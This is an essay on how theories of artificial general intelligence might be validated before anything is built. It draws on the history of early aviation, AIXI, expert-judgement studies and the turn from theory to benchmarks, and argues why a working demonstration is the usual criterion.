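# How to validate a theory of artificial general intelligence before building it, and why demonstration is the usual criterion

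## What it would mean to validate a theory of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and perform a wide range of cognitive tasks, including ones its makers did not foresee. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as a chess program. People have tried to build general machines since the early days of computing. In the *Introduction* to *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel recall that two early attempts, the General Problem Solver and the Fifth Generation project, missed their goals, and that most researchers then turned to narrower problems. They also found no theory of AGI that the whole field accepted. Many theories compete, and anyone who proposes another has to persuade colleagues and funders that it deserves years of work.

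Validating a theory of AGI means giving other people good reason to believe that the theory is right, or that a machine built on it would work. Validation by demonstration means building the system and showing what it does. Theoretical justification means supporting the theory with an argument, a proof or its fit with existing evidence, without the finished system.

The designers of early aircraft faced a similar problem in an easier form. In 1900 and 1901 the Wright brothers built two gliders with the accepted formula for lift, which Centennial of Flight's *The Wright Story* gives as

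L = C_L × K × S × V²

where L is the lift, C_L a coefficient that depends on the wing, K a coefficient for air pressure, S the wing's surface area and V its speed through the air. The 1901 glider developed only a third of the lift that the formula promised, according to NASA. From their flights the brothers concluded that K, for which everyone used 0.005, was nearer 0.0033. That correction still left the predicted lift at about double the real one, so they began to doubt the published values of C_L as well.

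That autumn they built a wind tunnel. They made between 100 and 200 small wing shapes out of sheet steel and measured the lift and drag of each with two home-made balances. Then they picked about thirty of the best and varied one feature at a time. They used the figures to design the 1902 glider, which overcame the faults of their earlier gliders, and the propellers of the 1903 aircraft.

The Wright brothers could test wings in a wind tunnel because area and speed are separate factors in the lift formula. A coefficient measured on a small piece of steel therefore applied, approximately, to a wing large enough to carry a man. The brothers also knew that they needed the coefficient to work out whether a wing would produce enough lift to keep the machine up.

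Nobody has agreed on a quantity to measure in a small piece of a mind, as engineers measure lift on a model wing in a wind tunnel. A program's responses to its inputs can mislead, because a program that wins at chess may do nothing else, and a big enough table of stored replies can pass for conversation. No one knows which internal process would indicate an ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as lift indicates whether a wing can stay up. AI companies do measure small models closely, above all for how badly they predict the next word of a text. That is probably the nearest thing the field has to a wind-tunnel measurement, and researchers dispute how much they can learn from it about general intelligence.

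There may not even be one quantity to find. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people can sometimes compare things they cannot measure, because the comparison may fail for some pairs or there may be no natural unit. Intelligence may differ in this way from lift, which has a unit. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* begins its critique with the familiar picture of intelligence growing exponentially, which presupposes that all intelligences can be ordered along a single line. If they cannot, then something other than intelligence is growing exponentially.

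### Theories, designs and systems

A theory of AGI is an account of what general intelligence is and how a machine could have it. One example is the claim that a neural network trained to predict the next word of enough text will become generally intelligent. A design specifies a machine in enough detail that someone could try to build it. A design based on this claim would give the network's size and layout, its training text and the training procedure.

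In *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, the computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom (2025) divides the machine into an architecture and its variable content. The architecture consists of the fixed structures and processes, such as memories and a learning mechanism. An example is the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, which can be described in a modest number of equations. The variable content is the knowledge, skills and parameter values the architecture needs before it behaves usefully. In a large language model, this content can run to trillions of numbers, all set by training. In older architectures built on symbols and rules, programmers write much of it by hand.

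Architecture and variable content together make a system. Centaur, a model of human behaviour, is one. Its makers took a version of the language model Llama 3 and trained it further on the results of 160 psychological experiments, so the new system kept the old architecture and differed in its content. (Usage varies. Wang and Goertzel use "architecture" for the blueprint of a whole system, which is closer to what "design" means here.)

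Rosenbloom uses Newton's law of gravitation, F = G(m₁ × m₂)/r², to explain why the split matters for validation. The equation is the fixed structure, and the two masses, the distance between them and perhaps the constant G are the variable content. Without values for these, one can still predict that larger masses and shorter distances mean more force, and that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. But one can't predict whether a given moon will stay in its orbit or what a stone weighs. With the Earth's mass and radius and a one-kilogram stone filled in, the equation gives a force of about 9.8 newtons, which anyone can check with a spring balance.

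An architecture for a mind is harder to test in advance than Newton's equation. Astronomers can separately measure the few values the equation needs, but nobody has the trillions of values a language model needs until training is over, and by then the system exists. Rosenbloom notes that before then there is little behaviour to compare with anything, except perhaps the earliest stages of learning.

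He does allow exceptions. The Common Model of Cognition is a description, agreed on by a number of researchers, of the parts that a humanlike mind must have. In 2021 a team used it to predict how the functional circuits of the human brain connect, and its predictions beat those of standard models from neuroscience. The team had no variable content and no running program, so a bare architecture can face a real test and pass it. But the team tested a claim about the wiring of human brains, and the result doesn't show whether a computer built to the Common Model would be intelligent.

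### Three claims that "validated" may cover

Someone who calls a theory of AGI validated may mean that it is right about what intelligence is, that a machine built to its design would be generally intelligent, or that people could build that machine with the computing power, data and time they have. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Wang and Goertzel draw part of this distinction by separating the field's scientific goal of understanding general intelligence from its engineering goal of building practical systems that have it.

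AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, shows how far apart they can be. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to perform well in a large range of environments. Hutter (2012) recounts in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this idea has been turned into a formal measure for ranking agents, and that AIXI ranks highest. AIXI considers every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program could express and that agrees with its observations so far, and it gives simpler hypotheses more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the hypotheses by weight.

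Even if Hutter is right that this is what intelligence is, which many researchers would not accept, nobody could build the machine. AIXI weights each hypothesis by its simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Finding that length requires trying out candidate programs, some of which never stop. The halting problem, a classic result in the theory of computation, is that no general procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. Faster chips would not help, because no finite computation gives the required length, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains.

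Hutter's early paper on AIXI, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, describes its solution as "only formal" and claims to have reduced the problem of AI to computational questions, which anyone who wants to build a machine still has to answer. Hutter reports that computable approximations of AIXI have since learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But a proof that AIXI is optimal does not automatically apply to these approximations, because they are different machines.

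A machine can also work even if the theory behind it is false. The Wrights' 1901 glider glided up to 300 feet, although the lift figures used to design it were badly wrong. A machine might likewise be generally intelligent for reasons its makers had misunderstood.

### Why the definition of intelligence decides what counts as evidence

All three claims depend on the word "intelligence", which researchers define differently. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang sorts their definitions into five types. He describes a person and a computer in the same terms, each as a sequence of percepts (inputs), a sequence of internal states and a sequence of actions (outputs). A definition of intelligence then specifies which of these sequences, or which relation between them, must be similar in the person and the computer.

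| Intelligence defined by | What has to resemble the human case | Evidence that its supporters accept |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and outputs alike | A close match between the model and the brain |
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs, whatever happens inside | Conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's, as in the Turing test |
| Capability | Solutions to particular hard problems | Feats such as AlphaGo's at the game of Go, or scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) |
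| Function | The way a given type of problem leads to a solution, as in reasoning, planning or learning | A list of cognitive functions, ticked off one by one |
| Principle | The rule that leads from a whole history of experience to behaviour | Agreement with a general principle of rationality or optimality |

AIXI and Wang's definition of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources both belong in the last row. Wang has a stake in the argument because he also develops NARS, a system meant to embody that definition.

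Wang illustrates the difference with aviation, where flying is one engineering goal and flying like a bird is another. Someone who held to the second would have had to reject the Wrights' aircraft. Disagreements in AI are just as deep. Suppose a program gets high marks on a hard examination but never learns anything after its makers have finished training it. By a capability definition it is intelligent, at least for problems of that sort. A researcher who defines intelligence by structure would want to know how the program compares with a brain, which the marks don't show. Wang would write S(t) for the program's problem-solving score at time t and S′(t) for the rate at which that score rises with experience. He calls S(t) skill and reserves "intelligence" for something close to S′(t), which is zero for this program.

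People are split in the same way over whether AGI already exists. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes authors who think it does. They argue that we judge general intelligence in other people from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and that we should not ask more of a machine. Readers who accept that standard already have a great deal of evidence. Someone who thinks intelligence lies in the internal structure or the underlying principle can accept all of that evidence and still deny that AGI exists.

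Wang concludes that it makes no sense to apply a common measurement to systems built on very different understandings of intelligence. This seems too strong, because he also observes that nearly all the schools end up setting their systems tasks, so they could share a test. But they could not easily agree on what a good result proves, which is what matters for a theory of AGI. A researcher who cares only about capability has hardly any theory to get right beyond the performance, whereas one who defines intelligence by a principle is trying to get that principle right. Yet Wang expects most people to remain unconvinced until a machine built on such a principle is widely recognized as intelligent.

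There are five ways to validate a theory of AGI. Researchers can build the system and let others see what it does. They can explain intelligence well enough to show, before anyone builds the machine, why it would succeed. They can judge competing theories by criteria stated in advance, as Wang and Rosenbloom have proposed. They can prove mathematically, from explicit assumptions, that a design has some desirable property, such as making the best possible decisions. They can also run small, cheap versions of a system and use the results to predict how a much larger one will perform.

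## Why strong and weak designs look alike on paper

These five methods would be unnecessary if a careful reader could tell from a machine's description whether it would work. This is sometimes possible in engineering. Anyone who knows some physics can reject a perpetual-motion machine from the drawing. It is much harder with AGI. A design is sound if a machine built to it would be generally intelligent. An unsound design can have the same parts as a sound one, in the same arrangement and under the same names.

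### What every computer can do in principle

People who propose a design often argue that their machine could, in principle, carry out any thought that a person can, which may well be true but is almost useless for judging the design. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can imitate any other computing machine, given its description. A laptop can do the same until it runs out of memory, and so can a program in almost any programming language. If a computer can reproduce the workings of a mind at all, each of these systems could run the program that does it. Nobody calls the laptop intelligent for that reason, because nobody has the program. Showing that an architecture can run arbitrary programs therefore shows only that it is as capable as the laptop.

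Exhaustive search over programs easily passes the "in principle" test. Given any problem whose solutions a computer can check, the search generates every possible program in order of length, gives each one some running time, keeps returning to the unfinished ones, and stops when one produces a correct solution. If any program can solve the problem, the search will eventually solve it. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, programs that are 100 bits long, which is only about the length of twelve typed characters. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ programs a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all, and every extra bit doubles the time.

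Neural networks have a similar guarantee. Mathematicians proved around 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, if it is large enough. The theorem applies equally to networks that work well and ones that are useless. It doesn't give the size needed in practice or guarantee that training will find the right parameter values.

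A useful machine has to work with limited time, memory and data, and readers can seldom tell from a description how much of each a design will need. For some procedures, computer scientists can work this out mathematically. They can prove, for example, that a good method of sorting n names takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n × log n. The needs of a machine that learns about the world are harder to predict, because the amount of experience it requires depends on how well its built-in assumptions fit the world. One machine may learn to recognize chairs from ten examples and another from ten million, yet both designers can truthfully write that their system learns from experience.

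### Names that do the persuading

The names in a description can also make a design look better than it is. The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked such naming in his own field in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), where he wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He wanted his colleagues to stop fooling themselves, but not to give up strange ideas, which he thought were the only way to make progress.

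One of McDermott's targets was the programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, and so assumes what he ought to show. McDermott thought the name was more likely to mislead the programmer than anyone else. He suggested calling the loop G0034, then trying to convince oneself or anyone else that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. The passage appears in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), an online note titled after McDermott's phrase for such names. He also complained that the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement, and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

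Readers can apply McDermott's test to an AGI design. Suppose a diagram has boxes for perception, a world model, reasoning, planning and action, with arrows from each to the next, and a reader renames the boxes B1 to B5. A programmer could still build the machine if the accompanying text gives a procedure for each box. Without those procedures, the renamed diagram gives the reader no reason to think the machine will do anything.

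The test is less good at picking out a strong design. The transformer architecture has at its centre an operation called attention, which is itself a flattering name. For each word in a text it computes

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where each v is a list of numbers that the network has computed for one of the words, and the w's are weights that add up to 1. The weight is larger for words that are more relevant to the current one, by a measure that the network learns in training. Call the operation G0034 and a programmer can still build it from the equations. But nothing in the equations indicates that a large stack of these operations, trained on enough text, would be able to write computer programs. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation. So a reader who used McDermott's test on it would have learned that it was a real design, and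 could still have had no idea how good it was.

### The box that holds the difficulty

A design can give exact procedures for nearly everything and still leave out the hard part. Suppose a chess program is designed to list the legal moves, score the position each would lead to, and play the move with the highest score. This design fits both a program that loses to children and one that beats the world champion, because they differ almost entirely in how they score positions.

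Designs for AGI often contain steps such as "retrieve the relevant knowledge" or "form a useful concept". Deciding which knowledge is relevant to an unfamiliar problem may take most of the intelligence that the design is supposed to explain. A designer can leave such a step unspecified in good faith, expecting to fill it in later, and a half-built system may not reveal the gap either.

McDermott had noticed a related habit among programmers. As Ireson-Paine recounts in an essay on McDermott's paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a researcher writes version I of a program, identifies its shortcomings, and then acts as if version II were already written. This discourages other people from working on the problem, because they think version II is done. McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

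A recent paper shows how far an outsider can check a claim to have built AGI. In *Proof of Achievement of the First Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, Olsher (2024) claims to have created the first AGI and the first superintelligence, and says that many years of work for the US government have proven the system. He defines intelligence as succeeding at goals for which there are no rules, in unfamiliar and changing environments that one cannot control. He derives a set of requirements from this definition. The machine must, among other things, simulate the consequences of its options, understand causes and adapt to context, all without statistical methods or training data. Olsher argues that his system meets the requirements and is therefore an AGI. He writes that a critic would have to show that the requirements are wrong or that the system fails to meet them.

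Readers can examine the logic without seeing the machine. Olsher calls his requirements logical consequences of intelligence, which would mean that anything intelligent must meet them. His conclusion also requires that anything that meets them is intelligent, and readers can ask what supports that. They can also examine each derivation. Olsher reasons that thinking involves asking "what if?", that this takes an understanding of cause and effect, and that a true AGI therefore cannot be statistical. People who believe that today's language models are generally intelligent would reject the last step. The logic alone cannot show whether the system really understands causes. Olsher refers readers to his results and earlier papers for this, and an outsider who wanted to confirm it independently would have to use the system or find tests by people with no stake in it.

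### How little approval is worth when sound designs are rare

Even a fairly good judge of designs will mostly approve unsound ones if sound ones are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 proposed designs are sound and the other 99,900 are not. A reader who approves 80% of the sound designs and 40% of the unsound ones will approve 80 sound designs and 39,960 unsound ones. Only about one approved design in 500 is sound.

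Now give the approved designs a test that a sound design is 1,000 times as likely to pass. If all the sound designs pass and one in 1,000 of the unsound ones does, 80 sound designs and about 40 unsound ones get through. A design that has both the reader's approval and a pass has a two in three chance of being sound. The same calculation in odds is

1 : 999 × 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 : 999

where 1 : 999 are the odds before anyone has looked at the design, and each piece of evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times as likely the evidence is for a sound design as for an unsound one.

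The reader's approval doubled the odds that the design was sound, and the resulting odds would be higher if sound designs were more common. If one in ten were sound, approval would raise a design's chance of being sound from 10% to 18%. Nobody knows the real proportion, but the history of general machines that disappointed their makers suggests it is small.

Unanimous approval from ten such readers, each judging independently, would be slightly stronger evidence than the test, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But ten people in the same field have usually read the same papers, and often one another's opinions.

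### The novice and the two experts

Most people who have to decide about an AGI project, such as investors and officials, can't evaluate the design themselves and have to rely on people who can. Those people disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably trust one of two rival experts more than the other, if the novice has no time to become an expert too. One could try to settle the issue oneself or try to judge how reliable the two experts are, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* divides the options. Goldman takes the second course, and he lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

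- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other
- agreement from additional experts
- appraisals of the two by other experts, including formal credentials
- signs of interests or biases that might distort their opinions
- their track records.

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice cannot verify. The novice may notice, however, that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, although he warns that smooth answers may come from practice at debating. It is probably a weaker sign for AGI, because a designer whose architecture can run any program has a ready reply to any claim that the machine could not do some particular thing.

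Agreement among experts helps only to the extent that they might have disagreed. Let X and Y be two experts who both approve a design. The likelihood ratio for their joint approval is the product of two ratios:

P(X approves | sound) / P(X approves | unsound)

and

P(Y approves | X approves and sound) / P(Y approves | X approves and unsound)

If Y approves whatever X approves, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, and Y's opinion adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X 80% of the time regardless of whether the design is sound. Y's approval counts as extra evidence if Y had some chance of catching a mistake that X missed. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees with Goldman that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he denies that dependent opinions are always worthless and thinks Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even on Coady's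 view, a novice should want to know how the experts came to agree. People who work on an architecture have often studied under its inventor, or joined the project because they already believed in the architecture.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, so they have a similar weakness. A university awards a doctorate to someone who has mastered the methods and beliefs that its examiners consider fundamental. In AGI, no examiner has been able to check those beliefs against a series of successful designs.

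Goldman illustrates distorting interests with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If only one of two experts has such an interest, the novice can reasonably prefer the other. Rival AGI theorists usually both have one, because company founders need investors and academics need grants. Goldman adds that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to win funds, which a novice would find very hard to detect.

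He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001 ordinary people could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something the novice doesn't. Luck is an even less likely explanation when there are countless wrong answers, as there were for the engineers who had to choose a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon.

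Nobody has a record of this kind for AGI. To establish one, a theorist would have to predict correctly which of many designs would work before anyone built them. Researchers have records on narrower questions, such as how to build a strong chess program, and a novice can give them some credit for those. A reader who thinks today's language models already amount to AGI can give their makers more. But one success with a family of closely related designs wouldn't show that the same people could judge a very different one. A working machine would help the novice more directly, because people can watch it solve problems, as they can watch an eclipse.

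### Whether experts can tell

Experts may be able to judge a design even though novices can't. Nobody can measure experts' accuracy on AGI designs, but researchers have measured it on ordinary AI ideas.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, who had published about 19 papers each on average. They gave the experts pairs of competing ideas, such as two methods of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. The pairs came from conference papers, so the scores had already been measured. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each judgement.

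The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate researcher on each topic after the fact, and this group was right 60.0% of the time. The experts often chose the more mathematically complex idea on pairs where it had lost. They also didn't agree with one another much. An individual judgement matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time.

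With only 45 pairs, someone guessing at random would usually get between 16 and 29 right, so the researchers could be somewhat better or worse than chance. The pairs were also a difficult selection. Wen and colleagues trained a version of the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up earlier papers. It scored 64.4% on the same 45 pairs and 77% on the full set of 1,585. The 45 pairs therefore contained usable clues that the experts had missed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later supported the finding that models can learn to do this, reporting that small models with similar training matched or beat the leading general-purpose ones.

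Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid researchers to carry out ideas that other experts had already rated. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced the other 24. All of them were prompting techniques, meaning ways of wording the instructions to a language model. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the results. Here are the average scores out of ten:

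| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments were run, reviewers rated the AI ideas higher on every measure. Afterwards the AI ideas scored slightly lower on every measure, but these differences could have been chance when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. Chance does not easily explain how far the AI ideas' scores fell. Much stronger models have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet since 2024, so we can learn little from these results about the quality of AI ideas today. They do show that expert reviewers can consistently overrate a whole class of proposals that read well.

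The average scores of the human ideas hardly changed, apart from the overall score, but averages can stay the same even if reviewers misjudge which ideas are good. Si and colleagues found that the correlation between ideas' overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With so few ideas, and with reviewers who often disagree, the study could have missed a moderate relation, but it found no sign of a strong one.

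The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers seldom mentioned weak comparisons with older methods or high computing costs until they saw results, when they raised both repeatedly. One AI-written plan called for a dataset that didn't exist. Si and colleagues had to abandon another project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method, a smaller version of the problem with an unspecified box in a design.

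The two studies are not fully independent. Chenglei Si worked on both, and Wen and colleagues tested their trained model on 33 comparisons from the projects Si's participants carried out. It got 63.6% of them right.

### From research ideas to AGI designs

A prompting technique that one person can try in three months is very different from a design for a mind. Si and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for ideas that need large-scale training.

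If the results did carry over, the invented calculation would assume a reader more accurate than they support. Someone who picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time provides evidence with a likelihood ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5. A ratio of 2 would require 67% accuracy, which is better than the hand-picked best experts managed. This comparison is only rough, because choosing between two ideas is a different task from approving a single design.

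Experts might do better with AGI designs than they did in this study. Wen and colleagues took their pairs of ideas from published papers, where both ideas were usually respectable and the winner may have won narrowly. Some AGI designs are much worse than their rivals. For example, an expert can see at once that a machine that searches through 10³⁰ programs will never finish. Experts may therefore be good at rejecting hopeless designs but poor at choosing among plausible ones. They could also spend months on an important design, whereas Wen's participants spent nine minutes on a pair.

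An AGI design has many more parts than a prompting technique, and any of them may interact badly with the others. Experts also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. A researcher who chooses the wrong prompting technique can find out within months, and GPT-4.1's score on Wen's full set rose from about 52% to 77% after training on 6,000 pairs with known results. Neither people nor programs have a comparable collection of AGI designs with known results to learn from.

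## The view that only a working system counts

Many people in AI consider a theory of AGI validated only when someone has built the machine and shown that it works, since even experts judge unbuilt ideas poorly. An argument for a design persuades only those who accept its premises, and AGI researchers have no agreed theory to take premises from. But almost anyone can see whether a machine does what its makers promised. The history of AI is another reason for caution, because theories that researchers were confident in failed when people built programs on them, and programs often surprised their authors.

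### Testing behaviour instead of defining intelligence

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed getting round the lack of an agreed definition by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He considered the original question too meaningless to discuss. In the game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

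The judge in Turing's test needs no theory of thinking, and the designer can't pass the test by arguing that the machine thinks. Turing's prediction also included a date and a percentage, so people could check it, unlike a claim that a machine could think in principle.

### Programs as experiments

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped to write the General Problem Solver, received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 1975. In their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976), they described every new program as an experiment in which the programmer asks a question and the program's behaviour offers clues to the answer.

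Newell and Simon applied this to their own theory, the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. Such a system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create and change those expressions. They insisted that the hypothesis could turn out to be false. By "sufficient" they meant that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. One working example would be strong evidence for this, but a failed program would hardly count against it, because a believer could always reply that the program was too small or badly organised.

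Newell and Simon wanted people to look at more than behaviour. A programmer can open up a program and see what went wrong. If a program that searches for mathematical proofs fails because there are too many possible steps to try, they pointed out, a few runs and a look inside will reveal the flaw, without anyone having to build 100 copies and collect statistics.

John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* gives an example from chess. The first people to write chess programs assumed, for plausible reasons, that a program's skill lay mainly in how it scored positions. They learned from experiments with running programs that it mattered even more which lines of play the program examined. When a program made a mistake, it had usually overlooked a line.

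### Promises and results

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, spent two months on it. Scientists had written to him that machines might have an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill compared earlier predictions with what had happened. After twenty-five years of work, the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club. Speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. A general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever".

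McCarthy, who had named the field, thought Lighthill had misunderstood what AI research was for. But he agreed that the inventors of some general schemes for intelligence, including the General Problem Solver, had published mistaken predictions of what computers would achieve by certain dates.

Lighthill wanted AI to compete with ordinary engineering. One of his examples was an automatic aircraft landing system that used conventional control methods. Britain's Air Registration Board certified it after demanding convincing evidence that its failure rate was below one in ten million. The board could set that standard without choosing between theories of control. To be 95% sure of that rate from demonstration alone, the makers would have needed about 30 million landings in a row without a failure. Nobody can have flown that many, so some of the evidence must have come from calculation.

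The report caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost ten years. Lighthill took only two months to see that AI programs had fallen short of what people had promised. He was worse at predicting which problems would stay unsolved, writing that machine recognition of handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach".

In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for much of the early work. Senior language researchers recalled in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) that this was "patient money" that did not require them to promise results. They showed each other small programs and judged them by whether any machine had done such a thing before. According to *A brief history of AI* (2021), DARPA began to ask for timelines and deliverables after Lighthill's report and a 1966 American report criticising machine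 translation.

In the late 1980s DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard as the groundwork for today's benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) presents it as an answer to a critic named Pierce, who had complained that the glamour of theory was deceiving the field. The organisers publish a task and a set of examples with the right answers, which competitors use to build their programs. The organisers then score the programs on examples the competitors have not seen, and they can do this without knowing how the programs work. In MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the best programs misread about 13 of the 10,000 unseen examples, an accuracy of 99.87%.

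Researchers could also measure their progress much more often than before. They could make a small change, keep it if the score rose, and try again, a process that *More than Marketing?* (2024) describes as hill climbing. Today researchers usually have to justify a new machine learning method by beating the best existing score on a relevant benchmark.

### From a few examples to many

Roger Schank argued in *Where's the AI?* (1991) that it was no longer enough to show a program working on a few examples. SHRDLU, a program of the early 1970s, held typed conversations about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. By Schank's count, it worked on 31 examples. He pointed out that anyone could reproduce this in a day by storing 31 sentences and the right response to each. People admired SHRDLU because they believed its methods would work on other sentences too, so they were trusting the theory behind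 the program more than the demonstration.

Schank had once relied on this kind of judgement himself. When he arrived at Yale in 1974, a colleague had written a program that recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten by comparing each sound with ten stored patterns. Schank decided that this was not AI, because the same method would need hundreds of thousands of patterns to recognise every English word. He thought a good speech recogniser would need a theory of how people understand language. In 1991 he still wanted such a theory, but he admitted a program could now conceivably store all the words.

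Schank had also concluded that AI researchers must scale up their programs themselves instead of promising that it could be done. He knew how much work this took. His students' program FRUMP, which extracted the gist of news stories, succeeded on about 75% of the stories in roughly fifty subject areas. Its sponsor in the Defense Department wanted to use it, so Schank had to hire people to add more knowledge, and after a year it was only slightly more robust. A later program, ATRANS, read only messages about international bank transfers and took about thirty person-years to get working. Schank's programmers spent much of that time on details that a theory of language would not cover, such as the abbreviations of bank names.

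### Theories that lost to computing power

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019) argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to build in what people knew about the problem. This helped for a while, but general methods of search and learning, run with far more computing power, later did much better. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, for example, statistical programs beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

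Even McCarthy, who knew computer chess well, misjudged what master-level play would take. He expected that better search would not be enough, and that programs would have to recognise the patterns behind chess players' ideas. The machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, although its makers also gave it a lot of chess knowledge.

Sutton chose cases that fit his lesson, and there may be problems on which built-in knowledge will keep its advantage. But capable people worked on the losing approaches and gave them up only when rival programs did better, which is good evidence for trusting results over arguments. Yet Sutton's lesson doesn't quite fit the view that only a working system counts, because if he is right, people can partly judge a design in advance by asking whether its methods would keep improving with more computing power.

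### How AI advanced without a theory

Engineers in many fields rely on a scientific theory of what they are building. Timothy Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, tries to explain how AI could advance so far without one. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of rigor:

- Conceptual rigor means using clear terms and stating one's basic assumptions. AI researchers have little of it when they talk about intelligence, as their rival definitions show.
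- Epistemic rigor means having sound standards for scientific knowledge. Researchers should be able to reproduce results, predict new ones and explain why they occur. In deep learning, which uses large neural networks, they can easily share code and data, but two implementations of the same method may perform differently. Apart from a few regularities such as scaling laws, they can predict little beyond settings close to those they have tried. They often can't tell whether a network's behaviour comes from its neurons, its training procedure or its data.
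- Operational rigor means making sure that a system meets a stated standard of performance. It includes benchmarks, as well as the testing, monitoring and extra training that make a system more reliable.

Aircraft engineers also need operational rigor, but they can draw on well-understood physics. Nguyen argues that in AI, operational rigor substitutes for understanding. A company can release a language model because it did well in tests, even though nobody could have predicted its behavior from a theory.

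Nguyen thinks this is possible partly because AI researchers can use the same scores to judge a system and to improve it. During training, a computer repeatedly measures a network's errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. Researchers then compare versions of the network on a benchmark and keep the changes that helped, without needing to know why. Medical researchers can't improve a drug this way, because they can't ethically try thousands of variants on patients.

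AI researchers also make the objects they study. Astronomers could observe the same planets for centuries while they worked out how planets move, but people who study language models keep getting new ones, with new abilities and faults, before they have explained the old ones. Theory is therefore likely to lag behind the models even if many people work on it.

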